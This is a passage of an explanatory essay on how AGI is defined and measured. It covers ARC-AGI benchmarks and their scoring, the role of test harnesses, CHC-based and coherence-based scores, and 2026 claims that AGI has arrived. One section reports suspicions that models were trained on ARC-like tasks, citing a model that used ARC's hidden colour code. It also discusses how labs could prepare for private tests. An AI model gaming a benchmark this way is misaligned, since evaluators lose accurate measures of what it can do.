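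Chollet published his definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid by drawing the answer from scratch. In one task the rule is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and in another to find the shape that appears most often. Only an exactly correct grid counts, and the original rules allowed three tries. Each of the 1,000 tasks has its own rule, and Chollet kept 200 tasks private.

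ARC assumes prior knowledge drawn from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what people are born with. This includes basic geometry and the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that some things act with goals, and that small quantities can be counted and compared. The tasks avoid language and pictures of real things. Chollet admitted that nobody knows exactly which knowledge is innate and that ARC may not have captured it.

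The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, reviews the results in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In 2020 the best competition entry solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best entry had reached 53.5 per cent by continuing to train the model during the test. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but rules that take more steps to work out. People need about 300 seconds for a task, compared with 30 on the first version. The winning entry of 2025 scored 24 per cent.

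Outside the competitions, language models that reason at length before answering also made progress, but the foundation came to suspect that some had trained on tasks like ARC's. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning. ARC uses that colour code, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code. A laboratory can prepare a model for the private tasks without having them, by having a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times.

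### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The first level is easy enough that random play sometimes finishes it, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. The games rely on an intuitive grasp of objects, geometry, agents and some physics, such as gravity and bouncing. They contain no letters, numerals or conventions such as green for "go".

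To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. They released 25 games and held back 110 harder ones with different mechanics. Of the 110, 55 are "semi-private", for testing commercial models, and 55 are for the competition.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game stayed in the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public set (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026).

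ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* bases a system's score on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes compared with people. For each level, the scorer divides the human baseline by the system's number of actions and squares the result, so a system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25 per cent. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking does not lower the score.

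The baseline was at first the second-best of ten players, The Decoder reported at the launch. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this target was so tight that one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's result. The baseline is now the median among players who completed the level, or the slower of the middle two if the number is even. A level can earn up to 115 per cent, so a player can make up for one poor level with a good one. *VISTA* (2026), which uses the official scorer, applies this cap after squaring.

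Here is an invented game with five levels, in which each level's weight is its number.

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 115% (capped) | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 64% | 2.56 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not finished | 0% | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 6.46. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 43.1 per cent for the game. The system couldn't have scored more than 10/15, or 66.7 per cent, without finishing the fifth level, however quickly it had played the first four. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

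### From under 1 per cent to 99.9

At the launch in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1 per cent on the semi-private games. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 0.4, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.2 and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.1. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 per cent.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 per cent in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the second set-up, with reasoning effort at its maximum, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize had expected even a machine that could finish the games to need many more actions than people.

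People still cost far less. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games. Chollet's formula does not account for this difference, but it matters if intelligence means coping with scarce resources, as Wang believes.

### The model or the software around it

The two Astra scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to carry the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and to summarise long histories.

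OpenAI had complained about the shared harness in July. It found that the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action and the oldest moves as the record grew. Without its earlier reasoning, the model had to work out the game again at each step. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a similar effect.

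With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this is 34 points above Astra's best result on the shared harness. The article also corrects TNW's earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8. Sol's score came from the shared harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 on the same harness.

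On the shared harness, Astra scored 35.2 per cent with no reasoning effort and 17.5 per cent with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning reasons more in its visible replies, which the harness keeps. If so, scores on the shared harness partly measure how well a model's way of taking notes suits that harness.

It would be odd to call a person a slow learner from a test that erased her train of thought after every move, so the adapter score seems the better guide to how efficiently a system can learn. The shared harness is more useful for comparing models, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with that harness. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

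Some harnesses give a model much more than a memory. Researchers at Duke University built one around three of the public games, and the foundation then tested it on others. In a variant of one game, it raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent. In another game, the model scored 0 with or without it. Chollet's formula suggests that if the harness is part of the system, anything in it that helps with a particular game should count as priors. A general-purpose memory adds little to those priors, while strategies that someone wrote after studying similar games could add a lot.

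### Can a model prepare for it?

Efficiency in actions only partly measures efficiency in learning, though *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's report on the previous year's competition, equates the two. The score counts the experience a system gains inside a new game, but not the knowledge and skills it started with. The slow learner in the toy comparison could look as efficient as the fast one if it had gone through 9,990 of its examples before the test began.

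The foundation relies on secrecy and novelty to prevent this. Both should stop a model from memorising the private games, but a laboratory could still train one on thousands of its own games in the same format. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges the risk, and ARC Prize's report on Astra gives no evidence on whether OpenAI did this. The report describes Astra writing compact notes on each game's rules and planning several moves ahead. These notes suggest that it worked out how particular games operate and didn't just rely on recall, but a model trained on many similar games would also write good notes.

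The human testers also had prior knowledge well beyond what they were born with. They were ordinary members of the public, many of whom have presumably played video games for years. Astra's result is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games of this kind in very few moves, but weaker evidence that it is highly intelligent in Chollet's sense, because nobody has measured how much relevant knowledge Astra or the testers started with.

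A test in a very different format would help to separate the two. Chollet proposed something similar in 2019: train a system on one game, then measure how quickly it learns related games that its developers have never seen. He also said that a good benchmark should predict performance elsewhere, and admitted that he hadn't shown this for ARC. The foundation says that the first two versions signalled the arrival of reasoning models, which later made coding tools far more useful. This is some evidence that ARC predicts performance elsewhere, but it is the judgement of the test's makers and covers only a few years. They also argue that these models remain limited to subjects well covered in their training.

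### Whose tasks count

ARC Prize once wrote that people could declare that AGI had arrived when a machine matched "the learning efficiency of humans". Astra has now matched it on the foundation's own games. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, calling the model "a meaningful step change". ARC Prize nevertheless declines to call Astra AGI, while executives at OpenAI and Nvidia have been less cautious.

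The foundation's reason is that the games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, so they cover a small part of what people learn to do. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. ARC Prize says it warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which makes it hard to accuse it of changing its standard after the fact. But it also says that its tests measure the remaining gap between AI and people, and that it will write new ones as the gap changes. As long as it does, no single score can settle whether AI has reached AGI.

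Chollet openly relies on human tasks. He says that a human frame of reference is necessary, partly because he doubts that any intelligence is general in an absolute sense, and he rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to put every agent on one scale. But his choice of scope, like their choice of reference machine, decides which tasks count most. Chollet's choice is easier to defend to someone who wants machines that can do human work, though others have no special reason to accept it.

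Some of the human bias may be less deliberate. Wang complains that the original ARC is entirely visual, and he sees no point in testing a robot on human problems if its senses are very different from ours. In ARC-AGI-3, people see a picture, whereas OpenAI's models received each grid as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on the benchmark depend on perception rather than planning. The foundation disagrees, and cites the game in which Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent while receiving the grids in the same format. The text format therefore didn't make the game impossible, but the harness may have made the grids easier to interpret.

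The benchmark's human scope also limits what it can show about minds more capable than people. It excludes games that hardly anyone can finish, so a system would get no credit for being able to learn things no person can learn. The total score stops at 100 per cent. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used on average 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than the human baseline, but very little of that advantage could show in its score.

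## Intelligence as matching human abilities

Chollet limits his tests to things people can learn, but he measures how efficiently a system learns them. A more common approach is to ask whether a machine can already do what people do, which is close to what most people mean by AGI. This approach doesn't require a reference machine, but it does require a list of tasks and some people to compare the machine with, and the main definitions differ on both.

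OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, skill at unpaid work such as raising one's own children counts for little, while skill at physical jobs such as plumbing seems to count in full. The standard can also change, because once machines do some kind of work for almost nothing, that work loses most of its economic value, and "most economically valuable work" then refers to other jobs.

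OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly also considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) reject this definition because a narrow technology can earn billions of dollars without being intelligent, as the iPhone has.

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris and colleagues (2023) replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a grid that rates its generality, as narrow or general, and its performance. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises the performance levels: an "emerging" system is equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better, a "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A chess program that no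 person can beat is therefore superhuman but narrow. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT an emerging AGI, as The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT is an emerging AGI according to Google Deepmind*.

Morris and colleagues rate a system by what it could do, even if nobody has deployed it, and they leave out physical tasks. These choices make their levels easier to apply than OpenAI's definition. But the levels are only a scale, so someone still has to choose the tasks and find skilled adults to do them.

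### Ten domains of ability

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. They chose their tasks using the list of abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory. Psychologists developed this theory over decades by giving people many different mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people do well. Most major intelligence tests now follow it, explicitly or implicitly.

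CHC has three layers. General intelligence, or g, is at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory are in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a string of digits, are at the bottom. One version has 16 broad abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues leave out smell, touch and bodily skill because they want to measure the mind, not sensors or limbs. They group the remaining abilities into ten domains worth 10 per cent each and count a system that scores 100 per cent as an AGI.

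| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get the top grade in advanced high-school exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems ranging from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
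| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story after two days' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Tell which flat pattern folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down what a speaker says | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| Total (per cent) | | 27 | 57 |

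Hendrycks and colleagues divide each domain into smaller abilities and score each one separately. In on-the-spot reasoning, 4 of the 10 points are for induction, which they test with Raven's matrices, a classic set of visual puzzles. They wrote two private sets and present each one both as pictures and in words. In each format, a system gets no points if it scores below the human median, 1 point between the median and the 90th percentile, and 2 points above that.

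Tests of long-term memory have stricter conditions. The tester presents a phone number, a face or a procedure, and asks about it in a new session after the system has had at least 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The system can't search the internet. Without the new session, a model could pass by rereading the earlier conversation, and the test would measure only its working memory.

Some of the pass marks come from existing benchmarks. A model gets the 4 points for not making things up only if it gives false answers to fewer than 5 per cent of the questions in the SimpleQA test. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient, because a model can do well on a dataset without having the ability it is meant to test. Graders must therefore use judgement, and two of them could give the same model different totals.

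GPT-5's scores are very uneven. It got full marks in mathematics but zero in memory storage, in visual reasoning, and on a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning. It can produce ideas quickly but scored zero for avoiding false answers. It reads, writes and calculates fast but is slow at tasks involving images or sound.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide such gaps by using strong abilities to make up for weak ones, a practice they call "capability contortions". A model that can't store memories can have weeks of documents pasted into its prompt, and one that misremembers facts can look them up online. Both workarounds are useful, but Hendrycks and colleagues think that the first becomes too expensive for work that lasts weeks and that the second doesn't replace a memory of one's own experiences.

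The scores on the website of Hendrycks and colleagues cover only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so they are little evidence of how the models of late 2026 would score. The zero for card sorting may well be out of date, because Hendrycks and colleagues relate that test to ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra has since done very well. But card sorting is worth only 1 point, compared with 10 for memory storage.

A model's score depends heavily on how the abilities are weighted. Hendrycks and colleagues weight them equally because they don't know which matter most in a machine, and they concede that other weights could be reasonable. In people, puzzles like Raven's predict performance on many other mental tests, but they may not in AI systems. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also starts from CHC but gives half the total to sensing and moving. A model with perfect reasoning and no body would score 50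 per cent under that scheme but could score 100 per cent under Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme.

### What an average can hide

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can be misleading. A system could score 90 per cent without being able to store memories, a deficit they compare to amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing how the total score is calculated. He objects that an arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain compensate for a missing ability in another, even though abilities depend on one another in use. For example, good reasoning is of little help to someone who can't hold the problem in mind.

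Very low scores pull down the geometric mean more than the arithmetic mean. For four scores, the geometric mean is the fourth root of their product. If one system scores 60 in each of four domains and another scores 100, 100, 36 and 4, both have an arithmetic mean of 60, but the first has a geometric mean of 60 and the second has one of about 35.

| System | Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
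|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 60, 60, 60, 60 | 240 ÷ 4 = 60 | ⁴√12,960,000 = 60 |
| Uneven | 100, 100, 36, 4 | 240 ÷ 4 = 60 | ⁴√1,440,000 ≈ 34.6 |

The two systems have the same arithmetic mean, but the even system has a much higher geometric mean. If the uneven system's last score fell from 4 to 0, its arithmetic mean would drop only to 59, but its geometric mean would drop to 0.

The arithmetic and geometric means belong to one family. Each mean in it comes from raising every score to a power p, averaging the results, and taking the p-th root. When p is 1, this gives the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati's measure is the average of these means as p runs from −1 to 1.

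| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 16 | 24 |

(The 58 comes from an earlier version of the scores, which now add up to 57.)

GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati gets 16 by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number. If that number were a hundred times larger, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 25, and if it were a hundred times smaller, about 10. No existing measurement shows which number to use. The geometric mean is also extremely sensitive to a score's first rise above zero. Fourati imagines a successor that scores 30 for memory storage and otherwise matches GPT-5. The arithmetic mean would rise from 58 to 61, and the geometric mean from 16 to about 55.

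He is right that an average of 58 does not mean a system is 58 per cent of the way to AGI. But his own measure penalizes a single weakness too heavily. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth would score a little under 40. A person with severe amnesia and otherwise excellent abilities would score about the same, yet few people would say she had lost most of her general intelligence.

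The result also depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. When Fourati applies a geometric mean inside each domain, GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning falls from 70 to 19 with the original weights, and to 5 with equal ones. Its score for auditory processing falls almost to zero, partly because it fails at rhythm and musical judgement. A tone-deaf person with otherwise normal hearing would also score near zero. Almost everyone entirely lacks some narrow ability, so a long enough list would bring most people's scores close to zero.

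Fourati offers some outside evidence. GPT-5's score of 24 is closer than its arithmetic mean of 58 to its results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between about 10 and 18 per cent, and GPT-4's 7 is close to its 6 per cent on a hard reasoning benchmark. But this is weak support, because the designers of those benchmarks decided how hard to make them, and an easier set of puzzles would have matched the arithmetic mean instead.

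### The argument that AGI is already here

In February 2026, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in a Nature commentary that current AI systems are generally intelligent by reasonable standards. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises the argument and hosts a long discussion of it.

Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors start from a common informal definition, under which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think people can recognise clear cases without one, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

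They then ask how anyone knows that another person is intelligent. People judge from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside the other person's head, and no single test is decisive. The four argue that machines should be judged the same way, and that language models have already given more evidence than anyone would demand of an individual human, including expert-level performance in some fields.

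Much of the commentary responds to objections. One is that models don't set their own goals. The four reply that the Oracle of Delphi, understood as something that answers accurately whenever asked, wouldn't either, but would still be intelligent. Another is that models have no bodies, to which they reply that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They answer the objection that models make things up by pointing out that people also have false memories and assert them confidently.

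Their reply about learning contradicts Chollet. Models need far more examples than children do, but the four hold that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level is as good a player as one who took a single year. That is true of skill at chess, but Chollet argues that intelligence is something other than skill, so the example will not persuade anyone who agrees with him. Elisa Freschi, a commenter, thinks the gap between children and models is too large for the chess comparison to apply, and that it suggests children recognise patterns while models rely on the quantity of data.

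Daniel Story noticed that the definition takes human abilities as its standard, yet the four accuse people of anthropocentric bias for bringing up bodies. If general intelligence means doing almost everything humans do, and some of those things require controlling a body, then the alien on the radio may be intelligent without having general intelligence. The four could avoid the problem by saying from the start that only non-physical tasks count, as Morris and colleagues do.

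Will Conner objected that general intelligence plausibly requires carrying knowledge from one domain to another, forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly. He argued that the Oracle example shows only that something can be intelligent in some sense without these abilities.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour. He used the example of a giant lookup table like Block's, and added a newer argument about evidence. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If she learns that people have spent years making convincing fakes, and that the shop may stock them, a glance is no longer enough. Similarly, good answers from a person are evidence of intelligence partly because we already know that a human brain produced them. Engineers built language models to produce humanlike text, so Maudlin thinks the same answers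 are weaker evidence when they come from a model, and that it isn't biased to treat the two cases differently.

Maudlin is right that where an answer came from affects what it is evidence for. But his further claim that no output alone could convince him seems too strong. Cutting open a fake apple reveals that it is fake, and a system that only imitates should likewise fail on problems unlike anything in its training. The more such problems a system solves, the less likely it is to be merely imitating.

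A simpler difficulty is that "almost all" cognitive tasks is vague. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-5 couldn't remember yesterday's conversation, which nearly every adult can do. Someone can agree with the Nature commentary if they think a few such gaps are compatible with doing "almost all" cognitive tasks, but not if they think memory is essential. The commenter David Duffy compared the gaps in language models to neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which destroys the ability to form new memories, and doubted that such a condition stops someone from being generally intelligent.

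### The claims of September 2026

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era". He added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Neither man defined AGI, so the AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers, compared Astra's results with tests that others had proposed.

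OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored lower on practical work, with 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which involves operating a computer, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. These figures come from the company selling the model, and most are percentages of tasks completed, which don't show how well a person would do.

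The AGI Society's list of tests includes Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something that its designers can't explain from its design. It also includes the Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the Employment Test, in which machines have to do the jobs that people are paid for. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It notes that Astra has not been directly tested on some other proposed dimensions of general intelligence, and that there is no generally accepted test for AGI.

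The AGI Society also warns against adding up what different systems can do. Days after these statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An unreleased, more capable model produced the proof, and Astra helped formalise and check it. Even if the proof is correct, it is not evidence that Astra could have found it.

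Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, answered Huang with a test that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had devised. The test has ten very different tasks, and they would accept success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The research company Forrester accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* argues that several of the ten tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. Forrester concludes that AGI exists but is barely competent, based on criteria it wrote down in August 2025.

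The accusation is only partly fair. Marcus's two standards do differ, but GPT-5 failed the earlier one as well. The same systems can pass or fail depending on the definition:

| Definition | Is it AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks | Yes | Current models do almost all cognitive tasks, in their judgement |
| Forrester | Yes | It meets the firm's own criteria |
| Morris and colleagues, "emerging" level | Yes | ChatGPT already had this rating in 2023 |
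| Morris and colleagues, "competent" level or higher | Unsettled | This needs a broad comparison with skilled adults |
| OpenAI's charter | Unsettled | This needs a list of valuable work and a comparison across it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No, for GPT-5 | It scores 57 per cent and cannot store memories |
| Fourati | No, for GPT-5 | It scores 24 per cent |
| Coffee Test | Cannot be applied to Astra alone | Astra has no body |

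The definitions of AGI that AI systems clearly meet either set a low bar or leave the verdict to someone's judgement. The definitions they clearly fail require competence in every domain, but those results are for a model from 2025. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, also concludes that the systems of 2025 fail when the standard is the full range of a well-educated adult's abilities. It adds that this standard does not specify whether a system may wait for a person to prompt it. Conner and the Nature commentary disagree on this point.

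### Which human?

Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, four of whom are doctors, and an AI gives better medical advice than everyone except those four. It is at about the 99th percentile of all adults but ranks below every doctor. Morris and colleagues use skilled adults as their standard, so if the relevant skill is medicine, the AI wouldn't count as competent on their scale. OpenAI's definition presumably implies something similar, since the people who do a job are usually trained for it.

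*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, instead proposes giving the same tasks to an AI system and a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, then reporting the system's percentile in each of ten faculties. Its co-authors include Shane Legg, who nearly two decades earlier had proposed, with Hutter, a measure that made no reference to people. The ten faculties overlap with those of Hendrycks and colleagues but also include attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking). Burnell and colleagues haven't put the plan into practice, and they say good tests are scarce for several of the faculties.

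They suggest that a system above the median in all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample, but the condition is more demanding than that. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (one half to the tenth power) would be above the median in all ten. People who are strong in one faculty tend to be strong in others, so the true proportion is higher, but it is still well below half. A machine could therefore fail to meet this standard and still be more capable overall than most people in the sample.

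The well-educated adult that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is even rarer. Full marks for induction require a score in the top tenth of the population, and the mathematics problems go up to competition questions and multivariable calculus. They acknowledge that 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not a typical graduate. Their score is useful for finding a machine's weaknesses, but it is misleading to say that a system scoring 57 per cent has 57 per cent of an ordinary educated person's intelligence, because such a person might also score well below 100.

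### Tools, and abilities no human has

People at work use calculators, notebooks and search engines, and OpenAI's definition gives no reason to deny them to a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues forbid search in most of the tests where it would help, though they allow it for questions about current affairs. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system with its built-in tools and give the human volunteers the same ones. They acknowledge that a system with internet access can pass a history test without remembering any history.

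The choice of what counts as part of the system could decide GPT-5's score for long-term memory, the most important score in its profile. An assistant might save notes after each conversation and search them before the next. It has a long-term memory, perhaps a better one than its user's, if the notes count as part of the system, but none if they count as an external tool. The ARC Prize results depended on a similar choice about what the software around a model could carry forward.

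A human standard is harder to apply to abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and the direct generation of images. Language models also take in text without seeing or hearing it, which Burnell and colleagues treat as an easier form of reading. They suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page. They expect to revise their list as machines develop other faculties that don't fit it.

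Hendrycks and colleagues already include one such ability on their list, awarding 3 points for generating images and short videos, such as a clip of a bear catching a fish. They think turning ideas into images is an important part of general intelligence today, although they recognise that people often need tools to produce a complicated picture. But no adult can produce a video without tools, so no unaided adult could score 100 per cent on a test meant to define human-level ability.

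CHC itself is unlikely to reveal such abilities. Psychologists derived it from differences in how people score, so it doesn't capture abilities that nobody has or that everyone has equally. A mind that could do many things no person can, but couldn't do some things everyone does equally well, could look mediocre on a human profile.

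## The view that no intelligence is general

Comparing a machine with people can test for general intelligence only if people have it. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner for his work on neural networks, thinks they don't and calls the concept "complete BS".

The claim that no intelligence is general can mean that no mind can be good at everything, that human minds are specialised, or that the word "general" has no settled meaning. Each reading needs its own argument. All three could be true even if some minds were far broader than others.

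### Why no mind can be good at everything

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known mathematical argument for this, the no-free-lunch theorems. These concern methods of search, which look in one place after another for a good result and can use what they have found to decide where to look next. Averaged over all possible problems, any two methods that never look in the same place twice do equally well. In symbols, for any two methods a and b:

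Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b)

Here f is a problem, which assigns a value to every place, and the sum covers all such problems. The number of looks is m, and d is any sequence of m values that a search might find.

Suppose three boxes each hold a 0 or a 1, and the aim is to find a 1. There are eight ways to fill the boxes. The table shows how many looks it takes to find the first 1.

| Contents, left to right | Opening from the left | Opening from the right |
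|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | Never | Never |
| 0 0 1 | Third | First |
| 0 1 0 | Second | Second |
| 0 1 1 | Second | First |
| 1 0 0 | First | Third |
| 1 0 1 | First | First |
| 1 1 0 | First | Second |
| 1 1 1 | First | First |

Either way, the searcher finds a 1 at the first look in four cases, at the second in two, at the third in one, and never in one. A more elaborate plan, such as starting in the middle and using the result to choose the next box, gives the same totals. If the first box holds 0, four cases remain, in which the other two boxes hold 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each unopened box has a 1 in half of these cases, so the searcher has no reason to prefer either, and even someone trying to avoid the 1s would find them just as quickly.

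Averaged over every possible problem, all methods perform equally well, so an experienced engineer does no better than someone who guesses. If this were the right way to judge minds, it would count against the idea of intelligence as much as against the idea of generality.

The theorem gives every possible problem the same weight, as if each box were filled by tossing a fair coin. Nobody can learn anything in such a world, because the contents of one box are no guide to the others. But the real world has patterns. Suppose the 1s are always at the right-hand end, so that the only possible cases are 000, 001, 011 and 111. Opening from the right finds a 1 at the first look in three of the four cases, while opening from the left does so in only one. A searcher who starts at the right and finds a 0 can also stop, because the other boxes must contain 0s too.

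Patterns help only a searcher whose assumptions fit them. If the 1s were always at the left-hand end, opening the boxes from the right would be worse than opening them from the left. A searcher who had seen enough sets of boxes could learn which end to start from, but only by assuming that future boxes will resemble past ones. The theorem gives good reason to think that every successful learner has an assumption like this built in. Legg and Hutter's measure explicitly includes one by giving simple environments more weight.

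In the February 2026 paper *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues use the theorem to reject any definition of AGI that covers every computable task, and they say that no such system is feasible. They also argue that a system that spends a limited supply of energy on a few tasks will beat one that spreads the same supply over infinitely many, because each task's share shrinks towards zero.

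That is a separate argument, since the theorem has nothing to do with energy. The argument also works only if effort spent on one task is useless for the others, but learning arithmetic helps with both carpentry and bookkeeping. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) extends a classical result about learning several related tasks together. The result limits how far a system's true performance can fall short of its performance in training. With n related tasks, the limit is tighter by a factor of about √n, so 100 tasks would tighten it by a factor of about ten.

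Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, but point out that it can hurt when the tasks compete for the same capacity, an effect called negative transfer. Which effect is larger depends on the tasks, and no theorem about all possible problems can settle the question for the tasks people care about.

Some problems are too large for any mind, however it divides its effort. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote in the 1950s. It was based on the idea that a machine can solve any problem if it can search through possible answers and check each one. LeCun says that Newell and Simon hadn't realised how quickly the number of possible answers grows. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to compare.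 For 20 cities, there are about 60 million billion. Some methods are faster than checking every route, but no known method finds the shortest one quickly in every case.

### The case that human minds are specialised

Goldfeder and colleagues describe two reasons people give for calling human intelligence general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as plan a journey, move around a room and think abstractly. The other is that a person can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues think both reasons are circular, because people define generality by what humans do and then conclude that humans have it.

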